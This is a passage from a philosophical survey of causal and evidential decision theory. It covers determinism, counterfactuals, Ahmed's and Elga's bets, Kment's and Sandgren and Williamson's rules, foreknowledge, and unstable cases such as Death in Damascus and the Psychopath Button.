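James Joyce rejects the first. As Fusco explains his view, if $L$ is true, one of the options is impossible for the agent, though she doesn't know which, so she isn't really facing a decision. She can therefore choose as if $L$ were false, in which case the long odds are better whatever the past was like.

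On Dorr's account of counterfactuals, the second premise is false because the past would have been different if she had chosen differently. If she took the short odds, $H$ would be true and she would win a dollar. If she took the long odds, $H$ would be false and she would lose a dollar. The counterfactual formula therefore favors the short odds.

A two-boxer may want to reject the fourth premise. She can defend an agent who takes the long odds and loses $1 just as she defends people who take both boxes, since that agent would have lost $10 by taking the short odds. McNamara finds this much harder to believe than the case for two-boxing, and quotes Boris Kment's comparison of the long odds to a bet that you don't take that very bet. McNamara is right that the cases feel different, but it is hard to find a principle that separates them.

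### Elga's two problems

*Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) considers two claims that a causalist will want to accept. The first is that if you care only about speaking the truth and are confident that a deterministic theory is true, you must say "yes" when someone asks whether it is. The second is that if one of your options causally dominates the other, as in Newcomb's problem, you must take it. Elga proves that no theory can imply both claims if it rates options by supposing that the agent performs them and calculating an expected utility.

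Suppose an agent can raise her hand or lower it. This time, let $H$ be the most inclusive description of the past on which $L$ entails that she raises her hand. In the first problem, she wins a prize $k$ if she raises her hand and $L$ is true, or if she lowers it and $L$ is false. In the second, she gets a large sum $m$ if $H$ is true, and she can add a small sum $t$ by lowering her hand:

| | $H$ is true | $H$ is false |
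|---|---|---|
| Raise | $m$ | 0 |
| Lower | $m+t$ | $t$ |

A causalist wants to raise her hand in the first problem, because she is confident of $L$, and lower it in the second, because lowering dominates.

Write $P_{\uparrow}$ for her probabilities on the supposition that she raises her hand and $P_{\downarrow}$ for those on the supposition that she lowers it. Raising is better in the first problem only if $P_{\uparrow}(L)>P_{\downarrow}(\text{not-}L)$. Lowering is better in the second problem, however small $t$ is, only if $P_{\downarrow}(H)\ge P_{\uparrow}(H)$. If she raises her hand, $L$ can be true only if $H$ is true as well. If she lowers it, $H$ can be true only if $L$ is false. Therefore

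$$P_{\uparrow}(L)\le P_{\uparrow}(H)\le P_{\downarrow}(H)\le P_{\downarrow}(\text{not-}L),$$

which contradicts what the first problem requires.

Lewis's and Dorr's accounts each get one problem right. Suppose the agent's credence in $L$ is 0.99, and that whether or not $L$ is true, she thinks $H$ equally likely to be true or false:

| | Small miracle | Different past |
|---|---|---|
| $P_{\uparrow}(L)$ | 0.495 | 0.99 |
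| $P_{\downarrow}(\text{not-}L)$ | 0.505 | 0.01 |
| $P_{\uparrow}(H)$ | 0.5 | 0.995 |
| $P_{\downarrow}(H)$ | 0.5 | 0.005 |

If a different choice would have required a small miracle, she lowers her hand in both problems, and so bets against laws she is almost sure of. If it would instead have required a different past, she raises her hand in both unless $t$ is more than 99 per cent of $m$, and so takes one box in a problem with the same structure as Newcomb's. Elga's proof shows that no compromise between the two accounts will satisfy the causalist either. According to McNamara, Elga thinks the causal argument for two-boxing applies equally to Ahmed's bet on the past, so causalists are under some pressure to take the long odds.

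### Credences that change during the decision

Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, replies that Elga's proof assumes the agent has the same credences in both problems. But an agent's credences about a prediction change as she makes up her mind, as in Newcomb's problem, so she may start with the same credences in both problems and act on different ones.

In Fusco's example, a woman lives in Hoboken and can take a free bus to Secaucus. A reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted the woman would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted the woman would go. The woman is 75 per cent confident that the predictor foresaw her staying, so the expected payoff is $7.50 for staying and $3.75 for going. As she decides to stay, she becomes surer that the money is in Hoboken, which makes staying look even better.

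Suppose she faces a different predictor, who has put $20 in her bank account if he foresaw that she would stay. There is another $5 in Secaucus either way. Whatever her credences, going is better by $5, and as she decides to go, she becomes surer that the $20 isn't there. So she can start with the same credences in both problems, but stay in the earlier one and go in this one. Fusco argues that Elga's agent can similarly become confident that she will raise her hand in the first problem and lower it in the second, with matching changes in her credence in $H$.

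If she faces both of Elga's problems at once, the prizes add up, and lowering her hand now dominates only if $t$ is greater than $k$. Otherwise, she is trading $t$ against an almost certain $k$, and a causalist can accept either choice.

Fusco is right that credences can change in this way, but that doesn't seem to be enough to answer Elga. Suppose that in the first problem the agent has become certain that she will raise her hand and still has credence 0.99 in $L$. Raising it is then worth $0.99k$. If she supposes that she lowers it and keeps the past fixed, as she must in the second problem, $H$ is still true whenever $L$ actually is, so $L$ would have to be false. Lowering her hand is therefore certain to win, so it is worth $k$. More generally, if supposing an act never changes the probability of $H$, Elga's chain of inequalities holds for any credences the agent might reach.

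The example of the two towns avoids this because a human predictor can be wrong. There is a possible history in which the predictor foresees Hoboken and the woman goes to Secaucus. But if the past and $L$ together entail that the agent raises her hand, there is no possible history in which both hold and she lowers it. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* suggests adding *impossible* histories to the usual theory of counterfactuals. If the agent could give such histories some probability when she supposes that she lowers her hand, Elga's proof would fail, but she would be basing her decision partly on things that can't happen.

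In Ahmed's bet on the past, the expected value of the bet at long odds stays $9 higher than that of the other bet, however the agent's credences change. Fusco accepts the corresponding verdict in Elga's second problem, so she seems committed to accepting that the agent should take the long odds here too.

### Keeping the laws fixed and the past fixed

Gallow gives up his fourth claim. He thinks that if the agent had chosen differently, there would have been no miracle. He also thinks that if the agent had chosen differently, the initial state would have been the same. But he denies that we can combine these two counterfactuals to derive an impossible history.

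On Gallow's semantics, a counterfactual is true if it holds in a correct causal model after an intervention on the act. To find out whether the agent's act influences whether a miracle occurs, Gallow considers histories not too different from the actual one. The act has this influence only if the same rule, in all these histories, determines whether a miracle occurs from what the agent does, perhaps together with other factors.

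Suppose the similar histories are those with small miracles, as Lewis thinks. In the actual history she takes the first bet without a miracle, but in slightly different histories with the same past, she takes it after a miracle. So no such rule exists, and her act doesn't influence whether there is a miracle. It also doesn't influence the initial state, which is the same in all these histories. Gallow shows that the same is true on Dorr's view, so he doesn't need to choose between the two views.

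A correct model can't contain variables that overlap. Suppose a die lands on five, which is both high and odd. If a model treated "high" and "odd" as separate variables, we could change one while keeping the other fixed, and the model might imply that if the die hadn't landed high, it would still have landed odd. Gallow therefore requires that every combination of values be possible. This rules out a model with separate variables for the agent's act, the initial state and whether there is a miracle, because the last two can together determine the act. We can keep the past fixed in one model and the laws fixed in another, but not both in the same model.

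In both of Gallow's bets, the agent now takes the option that pays $10, since the other would pay only $1. This is the right result, but Gallow's bet on the initial state differs from Ahmed's bet on the past. Gallow's agent is certain what the past was like and should bet on it, whereas the long odds look better to Ahmed's agent because the past is held fixed. In a model with variables for her bet, $H$ and her winnings, taking the long odds is still the better choice.

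A further difficulty may be that a model with a variable for the laws in place of $H$ also appears to pass Gallow's tests. Suppose $L$ is true and the agent takes the short odds. If we keep $L$ fixed and set her bet to the long odds, she loses $1. In the model with $H$, she would have won $10. These two results can't both be true, and Gallow's tests don't seem to favor either model.

### Letting the context choose

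McNamara thinks this conflict is a real indeterminacy and builds his theory around it. In his view, the nearest history depends on which questions matter in the context. In Frank's debate, the question is whether the law is true, so we keep the answer fixed and conclude that a glass of water wouldn't have made him wrong. The question must be about something the act can't influence, and each possible answer must be compatible with every option.

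In Ahmed's bet on the laws, the relevant question is whether $L$ is true. McNamara keeps the answer fixed, so betting for $L$ is worth 0.99 and betting against it is worth 0.01, as on Dorr's view. In Newcomb's problem, the relevant question is how much money is in the opaque box, and keeping the amount fixed favors taking both boxes.

The bet on the past raises two questions. One is whether $H$ is true. The other comes from an equally accurate description of the same bet:

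| | $L$ is true | $L$ is false, $H$ is true | $L$ is false, $H$ is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short odds | Wins $1 | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |
| Long odds | Loses $1 | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |

The long odds no longer dominate. The agent can't keep both answers fixed, because she can't take the long odds if $L$ and $H$ are both true. McNamara solves this by keeping neither fixed and counting every ordering of the histories the agent thinks possible as acceptable.

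To get credences in counterfactuals from these orderings, he compares each ordering to a sequence of histories drawn from an urn without replacement, with chances given by her credences. The first history drawn is the actual one, the next is the nearest to it, and so on. The history that would have come about if she had taken the long odds is the first one drawn in which she takes them. She loses $1 in almost all such histories, so her credence that she would lose $1 by taking the long odds is almost 1. In general, her credence that an act would have a certain outcome equals her credence in the outcome *conditional on* the act, so McNamara's formula gives the same values as the evidential rule. The short odds are worth about $1 and the long odds about −$1.

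McNamara therefore gets the intuitive answer in both of Ahmed's bets and still recommends two-boxing. But these results depend heavily on which questions he allows. If the question in Newcomb's problem were whether the predictor is right, that would favor one-boxing. McNamara replies that holding the predictor's accuracy fixed leads to backtracking counterfactuals, and that the agent must think she has the power to prove the predictor wrong.

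That answer is less convincing if the agent learns how the predictor works. Suppose the predictor deduced her choice from $L$ and a complete record of the past, and put the million in the box if they entailed that she would take one box. She can now describe her problem in terms of whether $L$ is true, as in the bet on the past, and McNamara's method seems to favor taking one box. But learning that the predictor used physics rather than psychology seems to give a two-boxer no reason to change her mind. Elga's second problem has the same structure, so McNamara avoids the dilemma by rejecting the verdict that the causalist wanted in that problem.

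### Betting on the past and the laws together

Hedden's bet has the same odds as Ahmed's bet on the past, but the proposition is that the past and the laws, whatever they are, determine that the agent takes the short odds. She is certain of determinism, so the proposition is true if she takes the short odds and false if she takes the long odds. The only possible results are therefore winning $1 and losing $1.

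Hedden argues that causal decision theory still recommends the long odds, because the agent can't cause the past or the laws to be different, and the long odds pay $9 more whether the proposition she is betting on is true or false. The counterfactual rule recommends the short odds. If she took the short odds, the past and the laws would determine that she took them, and she would win $1. If she took the long odds, they would determine that she took those, and she would lose $1. Hedden defends the rule by arguing that the past or the laws would have been different if she had chosen differently, although she couldn't have *caused* either to be different.

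This assumes that determinism would still be true if she chose differently. It would be if only the past were different, but this is less clear if there would be a miracle, since the history containing it might have no deterministic laws of its own. Hedden's defence also doesn't solve Ahmed's and Elga's problems. Someone who uses the counterfactual rule still has to decide whether the past or the laws would have been different, and the answer affects what the rule recommends in those problems.

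His charge against causal decision theory is also doubtful. McNamara isn't convinced that any version of the theory recommends the long odds, though he concedes that Lewis's and Skyrms's versions may give no advice. Hedden's proposition is compatible only with taking the short odds, and its negation only with taking the long odds, so neither can be one of Lewis's dependency hypotheses or a column in a causal dominance argument. On McNamara's own theory, no question about the proposition can be kept fixed, and the agent compares winning $1 with losing $1.

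Gallow considers a similar bet, on the proposition that the universe began in state $c$ *and* there are no miracles. No correct model can contain both this proposition and the agent's act, so his semantics doesn't settle what she should do. He thinks this is acceptable, because it is unclear whether the proposition is outside her control. She controls neither the initial state nor the laws, but someone can control whether two things are both true without controlling either one. Suppose someone could toss a coin but leaves it in her pocket. She can't control whether it fails to land heads, because nothing she could do would guarantee heads, and the same goes for tails. But she can control whether it lands neither heads nor tails, by deciding whether to toss it. The blog post *Decision-making under determinism* likewise points out that what follows from facts outside an agent's control need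 not be outside her control. If so, the causalist can't treat the laws and the past together as fixed just because the agent can't influence either one separately.

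## Rating options by the histories that remain possible

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, accept Lewis's small miracles but restrict how an agent may use them. Their example is Simone, who is certain that the laws of nature are deterministic. She can bet on a proposition $H$ about the past, and her credence in $H$ is 0.99. If she bets, she wins a car worth $10,000 if $H$ is true and loses $10 if it is false. But she knows that $H$ and the laws together determine that she won't bet.

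If Simone keeps the past fixed, betting is worth 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10 = 9,899.90, and refusing is worth nothing. Yet she doesn't bet in any lawful history where $H$ is true, so she can't win the car unless the laws are broken, and betting lawfully can only lose her $10.

### Counterfactuals that give no reason to act

Sandgren and Williamson grant that Simone would very probably win the car if she bet, but they deny that this is a reason to bet. On their view, a counterfactual of the form "if I did $A$, $O$ would come about" is *irrelevant* to deliberation if the agent is certain that $A$ and $O$ could not occur together without violating the actual laws. Trying to get $O$ by doing $A$ would then be wishful thinking. They leave open whether other counterfactuals can be irrelevant, for instance when a time traveller has told a soldier that he won't survive tomorrow's battle.

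This changes nothing in everyday decisions. A determinist thinks that the laws and the past already exclude many of the outcomes she is considering, but she doesn't know which ones, so she takes them all seriously.

They call their rule *selective causal decision theory*. To rate an option $A$, the agent picks out the dependency hypotheses under which she couldn't lawfully do $A$. She sets these aside for $A$, scales up her credences in the others so that they sum to 1, and calculates as usual. If $D_A$ is the proposition that one of the excluded hypotheses is true, the rule is

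$$V_{\text{select}}(A)=\sum_{K}P(K\mid \text{not-}D_A)\,U(A\,\&\,K).$$

The excluded hypotheses can differ from option to option. In ordinary causal decision theory, an agent can ignore a hypothesis only by giving it zero credence, which removes it for every option.

Consider Ahmed's bet on the past, with the odds as before and an agent who is certain of the laws. These combinations survive:

| | $H$ is true | $H$ is false |
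|---|---|---|
| Short odds | Wins $1 | Excluded |
| Long odds | Excluded | Loses $1 |

The short odds are worth $1 and the long odds −$1, whatever her credence in $H$. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor can make a mistake without breaking any law, so all four combinations of prediction and choice remain possible. Two-boxing is therefore still worth 1,000 more than one-boxing.

Schwarz doesn't think the bet on the past needs this treatment. In his blog post *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, he says that the long odds look better to him and that the serious problem for causal decision theory is the bet on the laws. Sandgren and Williamson reply to causalists who favor the long odds that an agent who takes them can gain only if the laws are broken, and that a causalist should explain why taking them isn't wishful thinking.

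### Is there a decision to make?

Joyce's answer to Ahmed was that an agent whose choice is settled by the past and the laws isn't really deciding. Sandgren and Williamson object with a case in which the past and the laws rule out just one of three options, but she doesn't know which:

| | Option A is ruled out | Option B is ruled out | Option C is ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
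| Option B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Option C | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Two options are open in every column, so even Joyce should agree that the agent has a choice. If she is confident that A is ruled out and counts every number in the table, A looks best. That is absurd, because A pays 100 only if she can't take it. Under the selective rule, A is worth 0, and B and C are worth 10 each.

Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* adds a bet on determinism. The agent is nearly certain that determinism is true. Betting on it pays $1,000,000 if she is right and nothing if she is wrong. Betting against it pays $1 if determinism is false and costs $1,000,000 if it is true. On Joyce's proposal, she should choose as if determinism were false, so she should bet against it to win $1. This is a serious objection to the proposal, because the agent would be ignoring the possibility she thinks most likely even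 when a million dollars depend on it.

### How certain the agent must be

The selective rule drops a combination of act and hypothesis that has zero probability given the act, so it can look like a form of evidential decision theory. Sandgren and Williamson answer that the agent drops the combination because of what she believes about the laws, and she can have those beliefs before she considers what her act would be evidence of. The reply is fair for Newcomb's problem as usually described, where one-boxing is strong evidence of the million and the rule ignores that evidence.

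Ahmed argues that an agent who follows the rule will take one box even when the predictor is fallible. Facing a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time could be described as a lottery, with a 99 per cent chance of facing one who is certain to be right and a 1 per cent chance of facing one who is certain to be wrong. If the agent excludes the impossible combinations in each case, she will take one box. Sandgren and Williamson reply that "certainly right" and "certainly wrong" aren't dependency hypotheses, because they don't specify what would result from each option.

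That reply helps less if the predictor deduced the agent's choice from the laws and the past, and she is certain that he did. Taking one box and finding it empty would then violate the laws, as would taking both and finding the million. The only outcomes left are $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. Defenders of the theory hope it can recommend two-boxing in every Newcomb problem. Solomon doubts this in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, and this case seems to justify the doubt.

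The rule also needs a standard of certainty. Suppose the agent is only 99 per cent confident that $H$ determines that she takes the short odds, and 99 per cent confident that its falsity determines that she takes the long odds. Sandgren and Williamson describe three possible standards and don't choose between them:

- If she may exclude only what she is *certain* would break the laws, she excludes nothing, and the long odds are $9 better again.
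- If *high confidence* is enough, she excludes the same combinations as before and takes the short odds.
- If she must *know* that an outcome would break the laws, the answer depends on what she knows.

Teddy Seidenfeld objected to theories on which a tiny drop from certainty changes what an agent should do. A defender of the strict standard can reply that the drop matters because it makes an impossible win possible. But Ahmed's agent was only *almost* certain of the laws, so the strict standard doesn't solve his original example. A threshold solves it, but the cut-off will be arbitrary or vague.

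### Keeping the laws fixed

The selective rule doesn't help with Ahmed's bet on the laws. Either bet could lawfully win, depending on whether $L$ is true, so the agent has nothing to exclude. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren therefore propose a separate repair, in which the dependency hypotheses for this bet are that $L$ is true and that $L$ is false. An agent who is confident of $L$ should then bet on $L$.

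They offer two ways to justify those hypotheses, one of which uses impossible histories. If the agent bet against $L$, the past and the laws would be the same, even though they entail that she bets for $L$. Such a history should contain as few impossibilities as it can. Otherwise the nearest history in which she doesn't bet for $L$ might be one in which she also bets for it and still wins.

The other way is to interpret the bet as being about the laws of *this* history, the one the agent is actually in. Suppose $L$ holds in this history. If she had bet against $L$, a small miracle would have occurred, but it would still be true that $L$ holds in this history, so she would have lost.

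A bookmaker could insist that the bet is about the laws of whichever history results from the agent's choice. Williamson and Sandgren answer that her choice would then affect what each bet would win, which can't happen in a genuine decision. (They can also fall back on impossible histories.) The first answer is awkward because they object when Joyce dismisses a problem as not a real decision. They can handle both of Ahmed's bets by combining this repair with the selective rule, but, as Kment complains, the two parts are largely unrelated.

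### Kment's rule

Kment tries to solve both problems with the idea that a deliberating agent should accept the facts her decision doesn't causally affect and ask which option is best given those facts. He makes this precise with the following terms.

- An *unaffected fact* is a truth that the decision does not cause, directly or through a chain of causes, and that is distinct from the options themselves. Without backward causation, these include all truths about the past and about the laws.
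- A *background* $b$ is a complete specification of what the unaffected facts might be.
- $\Diamond A$ is the proposition that $A$ is compatible with the unaffected facts taken together. It is true if some possible history contains $A$ and matches the actual history in all of them.
- The *real value* of $A$ is the utility of the outcome in those matching histories. Kment considers only cases in which an option and a background together fix a single outcome, $o_{A,b}$.

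If the unaffected facts exclude $A$, no possible history matches them and contains $A$, so $A$ has no real value. Kment's agent therefore rates $A$ on the assumption that it has one:

$$V_{\text{Kment}}(A)=\sum_b P(b\mid \Diamond A)\,U(o_{A,b}).$$

He supports the rule by imagining a better-informed adviser, a rational version of the agent who shares her utilities and knows every unaffected fact. The agent should value an option at her best estimate of the value this adviser would give it. If the unaffected facts rule out $A$, the adviser cannot assign it a value, because he would have to imagine that a fact he knows to be fixed was different.

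Kment's rule also differs from imaging here. If the agent images on an option that the laws and the past exclude, some probability moves to histories with different laws or a different past, even if she is certain that those are not the actual laws or past. Under Kment's rule, she first discards the backgrounds that exclude the option, so probability moves only between histories that share a background.

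The rule treats the past and the laws *together* as fixed, which Gallow thought a causalist couldn't do. Kment stipulates that any truth solely about the past, the laws or both is unaffected. Under determinism, this has the strange consequence that whether a fact is affected can depend on how it is expressed. The laws plus the complete state of the world yesterday entail the laws plus its complete state tomorrow, and vice versa, but the stipulation guarantees only that the first conjunction is unaffected. Kment accepts this consequence. Someone who thinks that an agent can control a combination of facts without controlling any of them separately will reject the stipulation, and with it the rule's verdict on Ahmed's bets.

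### The rules compared

In the bet on the past, an agent certain of determinism knows that they can take the short odds only in backgrounds with $H$ and the long odds only in the others. The short odds are therefore worth $1 and the long odds −$1, as under the selective rule.

In Newcomb's problem, Kment's advice depends on whether the agent thinks the unaffected facts determine her choice. Suppose again that the predictor is 99 per cent accurate and that she thinks she is equally likely to choose either way. If she is certain that these facts don't determine her choice, both options are compatible with every background, and she should take both boxes. If she is certain that they do, one-boxing is compatible only with the backgrounds in which she takes one box. By her credences, the box is full in 99 per cent of those, so she should take one box.

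| Case | Option | Selective rule | Kment's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, choice not determined | One box | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| | Two boxes | 501,000 | 501,000 |
| Newcomb, choice determined but predictor fallible | One box | 500,000 | 990,000 |
| | Two boxes | 501,000 | 11,000 |
| Bet on the past | Short odds | 1 | 1 |
| | Long odds | −1 | −1 |

Kment proves that his theory is a mixture of its two rivals. If $D$ is the proposition that the unaffected facts determine whether the agent does $A$, then

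$$V_{\text{Kment}}(A)=P(D\mid\Diamond A)\,V_{\text{evid}}(A\mid D)+P(\text{not-}D\mid\Diamond A)\,V_{\text{count}}(A\mid \text{not-}D),$$

where each value on the right is calculated on the assumption after the bar. Suppose the agent's credence that something determines her choice is only 1 per cent, and the other numbers are as before. One-boxing then scores about 502,500 and two-boxing about 498,500. The balance tips towards one-boxing once that credence exceeds about 0.2 per cent. Almost anyone who takes determinism at all seriously should therefore take one box, which is a large concession for a theory meant to respect the case for two-boxing.

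Kment is open about the evidential part of his theory, but a causalist may still object to how it enters. For an agent who is certain that something determines her choice, "one-boxing is compatible with the unaffected facts" is true exactly when she one-boxes. By assuming it, she assumes the news about herself that causal decision theory tells her to ignore. Kment also has to restrict the two-boxer's dominance principle, which requires only that the choice doesn't influence the states. He accepts it only where the states are also equally probable whichever option the agent assumes to be compatible with the unaffected facts. He can defend this restriction by pointing to the bet on the past, where the unrestricted principle favors the long odds.

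The options' relative values can also jump suddenly. Suppose the agent is certain that the past and the laws give one option a chance of 0.9999 but don't guarantee it. Two-boxing is then worth 1,000 more than one-boxing. If she becomes certain that they do guarantee it, one-boxing is worth 979,000 more than two-boxing. Kment replies that her credences *given* $\Diamond A$ jump too, since an option with a chance of 0.0001 is still compatible with the facts and an option with no chance isn't. That explains the jump but does little to show that a difference of one in ten thousand should decide what she does.

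### Two test cases

Kment argues that his rule can do better than the selective one when a bet depends on the laws and on something else. In his example, someone yesterday tossed a coin with a 0.4 chance of heads. An agent who is certain that determinism is true can raise her arm or keep it down. Let $N$ be the proposition that the past and the laws determine that she keeps it down. If she raises it, she wins a dollar if $N$ is true *or* the coin landed heads. If she keeps it down, she wins a dollar if $N$ is true *and* the coin landed tails.

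If she raises her arm, $N$ is false, so she can win only on heads, with a chance of 0.4. If she keeps it down, $N$ is true, so she wins on tails, with a chance of 0.6. By Kment's rule she should keep it down. But she could lawfully win or lose by either act, so Sandgren and Williamson's test excludes no outcome. If $n$ is her credence in $N$, raising her arm scores $0.6n+0.4$ and keeping it down scores $0.6n$. Sandgren and Williamson could get Kment's answer by dividing the possibilities more finely, into hypotheses about $N$ and the coin, but their dependency hypotheses describe only what each act would lead to.

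The other case is harder for Kment. The agent must assert $L$ or deny it, and cares only about speaking the truth. A random device chose between three possibilities with these chances:

| Chance | Is $L$ true? | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Yes | Determined to deny $L$ |
| 0.1 | Yes | Determined to assert $L$ |
| 0.3 | No | Not determined; 1/7 chance that she asserts $L$ |

Her credence in $L$ is 0.7. Asserting $L$ is compatible only with the possibilities that have chances 0.1 and 0.3, so its value is 0.1/0.4 = 1/4. Denying $L$ is compatible with those that have chances 0.6 and 0.3, so its value is 0.3/0.9 = 1/3. By Kment's rule, she should therefore deny $L$, even though she thinks it is probably true.

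Kment finds this plausible on reflection. He argues that asserting $L$ rules out the first possibility but gives no reason to change the three-to-one ratio between the others, since she influences neither. Yet if she asserts $L$, she should still think it 0.7 likely that she spoke truly, and if she denies $L$, 0.3 likely. Ahmed objected that an agent who follows causal decision theory bets against laws she believes in, and an agent who follows Kment's rule does the same here.

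### News from the future

So far the agent has been certain of something about the laws or the past. She might also have reliable news of the future. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow uses "foreknowledge" for knowledge caused by the future event it is about, as when an oracle sees what will happen and reports it. Lewis thought such cases much more troublesome than Newcomb's problem.

Suppose you can pay $50 for a bet that pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads, so you would gain $100 or lose $50. Someone will toss the coin whether or not you bet, and the oracle tells you that it will land tails. If you use the coin's chances to work out what would happen if you bet, betting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = $25, regardless of the oracle's prediction. This method therefore recommends betting, which is terrible advice when the oracle has told you that the coin will land tails.

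One remedy is to revise the chances. Ned Hall and others hold that once you know the oracle's result, the chance of tails is no longer a half. Huw Price extends this idea from chance to causation. He thinks that causal and evidential decision theory are the objective and subjective sides of a single practice, as chance and credence are. On this view, if foreknowledge changes which results an agent should expect from her acts, it also changes what she should count as their effects, so the two theories no longer conflict. Gallow describes this as a move towards a subjectivist theory of causation.

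Gallow accepts that the coin still has a 50 per cent chance of heads and that your bet has no influence on how it lands. You should therefore keep the result fixed, as in Morgenbesser's case. The coin lands tails in every history you take seriously, so betting is worth −$50. Sobel's condition that a history in which you bet keeps all its probability isn't enough to give this result. If $c$ is your credence that you will bet, betting would then be worth $25-75c$, and you should bet if you were fairly sure that you wouldn't. Lewis's own formula does give the wrong advice here. Gallow doesn't deny this, but claims that foreknowledge poses no new problem for causal decision theory in general.

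Price and Gallow agree that you should decline, but they seem to disagree about another of Gallow's cases. On Christmas Eve there are two wrapped gifts, one for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You must put a decorative sticker on one of them, and the oracle tells you that the gift you choose contains the toy. If causation depends on what an agent can rationally expect from her acts, putting the sticker on your own gift looks like a way to get the toy. Hitchcock's theory also tells you to put it there. His agent first supposes the act and then takes account of what the oracle said, so putting the sticker on your own gift is worth 1 and putting it on your sister's is worth 0.

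Gallow says you have no reason to prefer either gift, because the sticker can't change what is inside. He imagines that your sister must pay $90 to put the sticker on her own gift, and that you can see into both boxes. Whatever you see, she would be wasting the $90. An evidentialist can answer that you have information your sister lacks. But causalists already use this kind of argument for two-boxing, so the case gives them no new reason to change their theory or their view of causation.

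Foreknowledge is more confusing when the agent's choice influences the event she has heard about. Stern recommends that she keep such news fixed when she supposes each option. Gallow objects with a case in which an oracle tells the agent that she will soon be $100 richer, and she then chooses between $1 and $100. If she keeps the news fixed, taking the $1 would also leave her $100 richer, so the two options seem equally good, even though the news was true only because she was going to take the $100.

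In a case that Gallow takes from Adam Bales, a pauper must go into battle tomorrow. He has a 90 per cent chance of surviving with armour and 10 per cent without it, but armour would cost his life's savings. The oracle tells him that he will survive, but not that he will survive *whatever he does*. If he is going to buy the armour, it will probably be what saves him, so the prediction alone doesn't show that he should save his money. The evidential rule still favours saving it, given utilities of 11 for surviving with his savings and 10 for surviving without them.

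Kment's rule, as it stands, doesn't cover the pauper, because his choice and the unaffected facts together leave his survival to chance. Gallow gives dying with his savings a utility of 1 and dying without them 0. If $c$ is the pauper's credence that he will buy the armour, buying it is worth $9+c$ and not buying it is worth $11-9c$. He should buy it if $c$ is above 1/5 and keep his money if $c$ is below. Gallow thinks causal decision theory is at fault because its advice can depend on what an agent expects to do, but he points out that an ordinary predictor, with no news from the future, can also produce this dependence.

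## Decisions in which choosing an option makes it look worse

The more the pauper expects to buy the armour, the better buying it looks. In other problems, an option looks worse to the agent as she becomes more confident that she will take it. Causal decision theory then seems to recommend whatever she doesn't expect to do.

### Death in Damascus

In a story from Gibbard and Harper's 1978 article, a man in Damascus meets Death, who says he will come for the man tomorrow. Death follows an appointment book that he filled in earlier by predicting where people would be. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) adds prices to the story. The agent values her life at $1,000. She can stay in Damascus for free or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and she survives if Death is in the other city. Death made his prediction yesterday, can't change it, and never errs.

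Let $s$ be her credence that she will stay. Since Death never errs, $s$ is also her credence that he will be in Damascus. Nothing she does now can move him, so she uses the same credence to rate both options:

$$V(\text{stay})=1{,}000\,(1-s),\qquad V(\text{flee})=1{,}000\,s-1.$$

If she is 90 per cent sure that she will stay, staying is worth 100 and fleeing 899, so she should flee. But if this persuades her and she becomes 90 per cent sure that she will flee, staying is worth 900 and fleeing 99, so she should stay. Under the evidential rule, she should stay whatever she expects to do. Staying is worth 0 and fleeing −1, because she dies either way and fleeing costs a dollar.

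### The Psychopath Button

Nothing the agent can do in Damascus looks good, so one might dismiss the case. In 2007 Andy Egan described a case with a safe option. Paul can press a button that would kill every psychopath in the world. He would prefer a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die. He is fairly sure that he isn't one, and also fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button.

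Suppose that pressing is worth 10 if Paul survives and −100 if it kills him, and that doing nothing is worth 0. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.95 conditional on his pressing and 0.01 conditional on his doing nothing. If he thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that he will press, his overall credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.057. Pressing won't make him one, so he uses that figure:

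$$V(\text{press})=0.943\times10-0.057\times100=3.73.$$

Under the causal rule, he should therefore press. Under the evidential rule, pressing is worth 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 100 = −94.5, so he should leave the button alone. Egan thought the second answer was obviously right and took the case to be a counterexample to causal decision theory. The counterexample is awkward because a person can agree with Egan about the button and still want to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

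### Options that survive being chosen

Jeffrey's test, which he used to defend two-boxing within evidential decision theory, is one way to say what is wrong with pressing. An option is *ratifiable* if it still looks best on the supposition that the agent has chosen it. In terms of dependency hypotheses, $A$ is ratifiable if, for every option $B$,

$$\sum_K P(K\mid A)\,U(A\,\&\,K)\;\ge\;\sum_K P(K\mid A)\,U(B\,\&\,K).$$

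Both sides use the credences she would have after choosing $A$. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is ratifiable and taking one isn't.

Pressing the button fails the test because, once Paul has decided to press, pressing is worth −94.5. Doing nothing also fails because, once he has decided against pressing, he is 99 per cent sure that he isn't a psychopath, and pressing is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. Neither city is ratifiable in the Damascus case either. A rule that permits only ratifiable options would therefore leave Paul and the traveller with no permissible option.

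Such a rule can also pick out a bad option. Suppose a nearly perfect predictor has arranged these prizes:

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $9 | $10 | $0 |
| Take B | $10 | $9 | $0 |
| Take C | $0 | $0 | $1 |

An agent who has chosen A thinks B would have paid a dollar more, and one who has chosen B thinks the same of A. Only C is ratifiable. But someone who takes C gets about $1, while someone who takes A or B gets about $9. It would be silly to give up $8 to avoid wishing for another dollar.

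### Letting the credences settle

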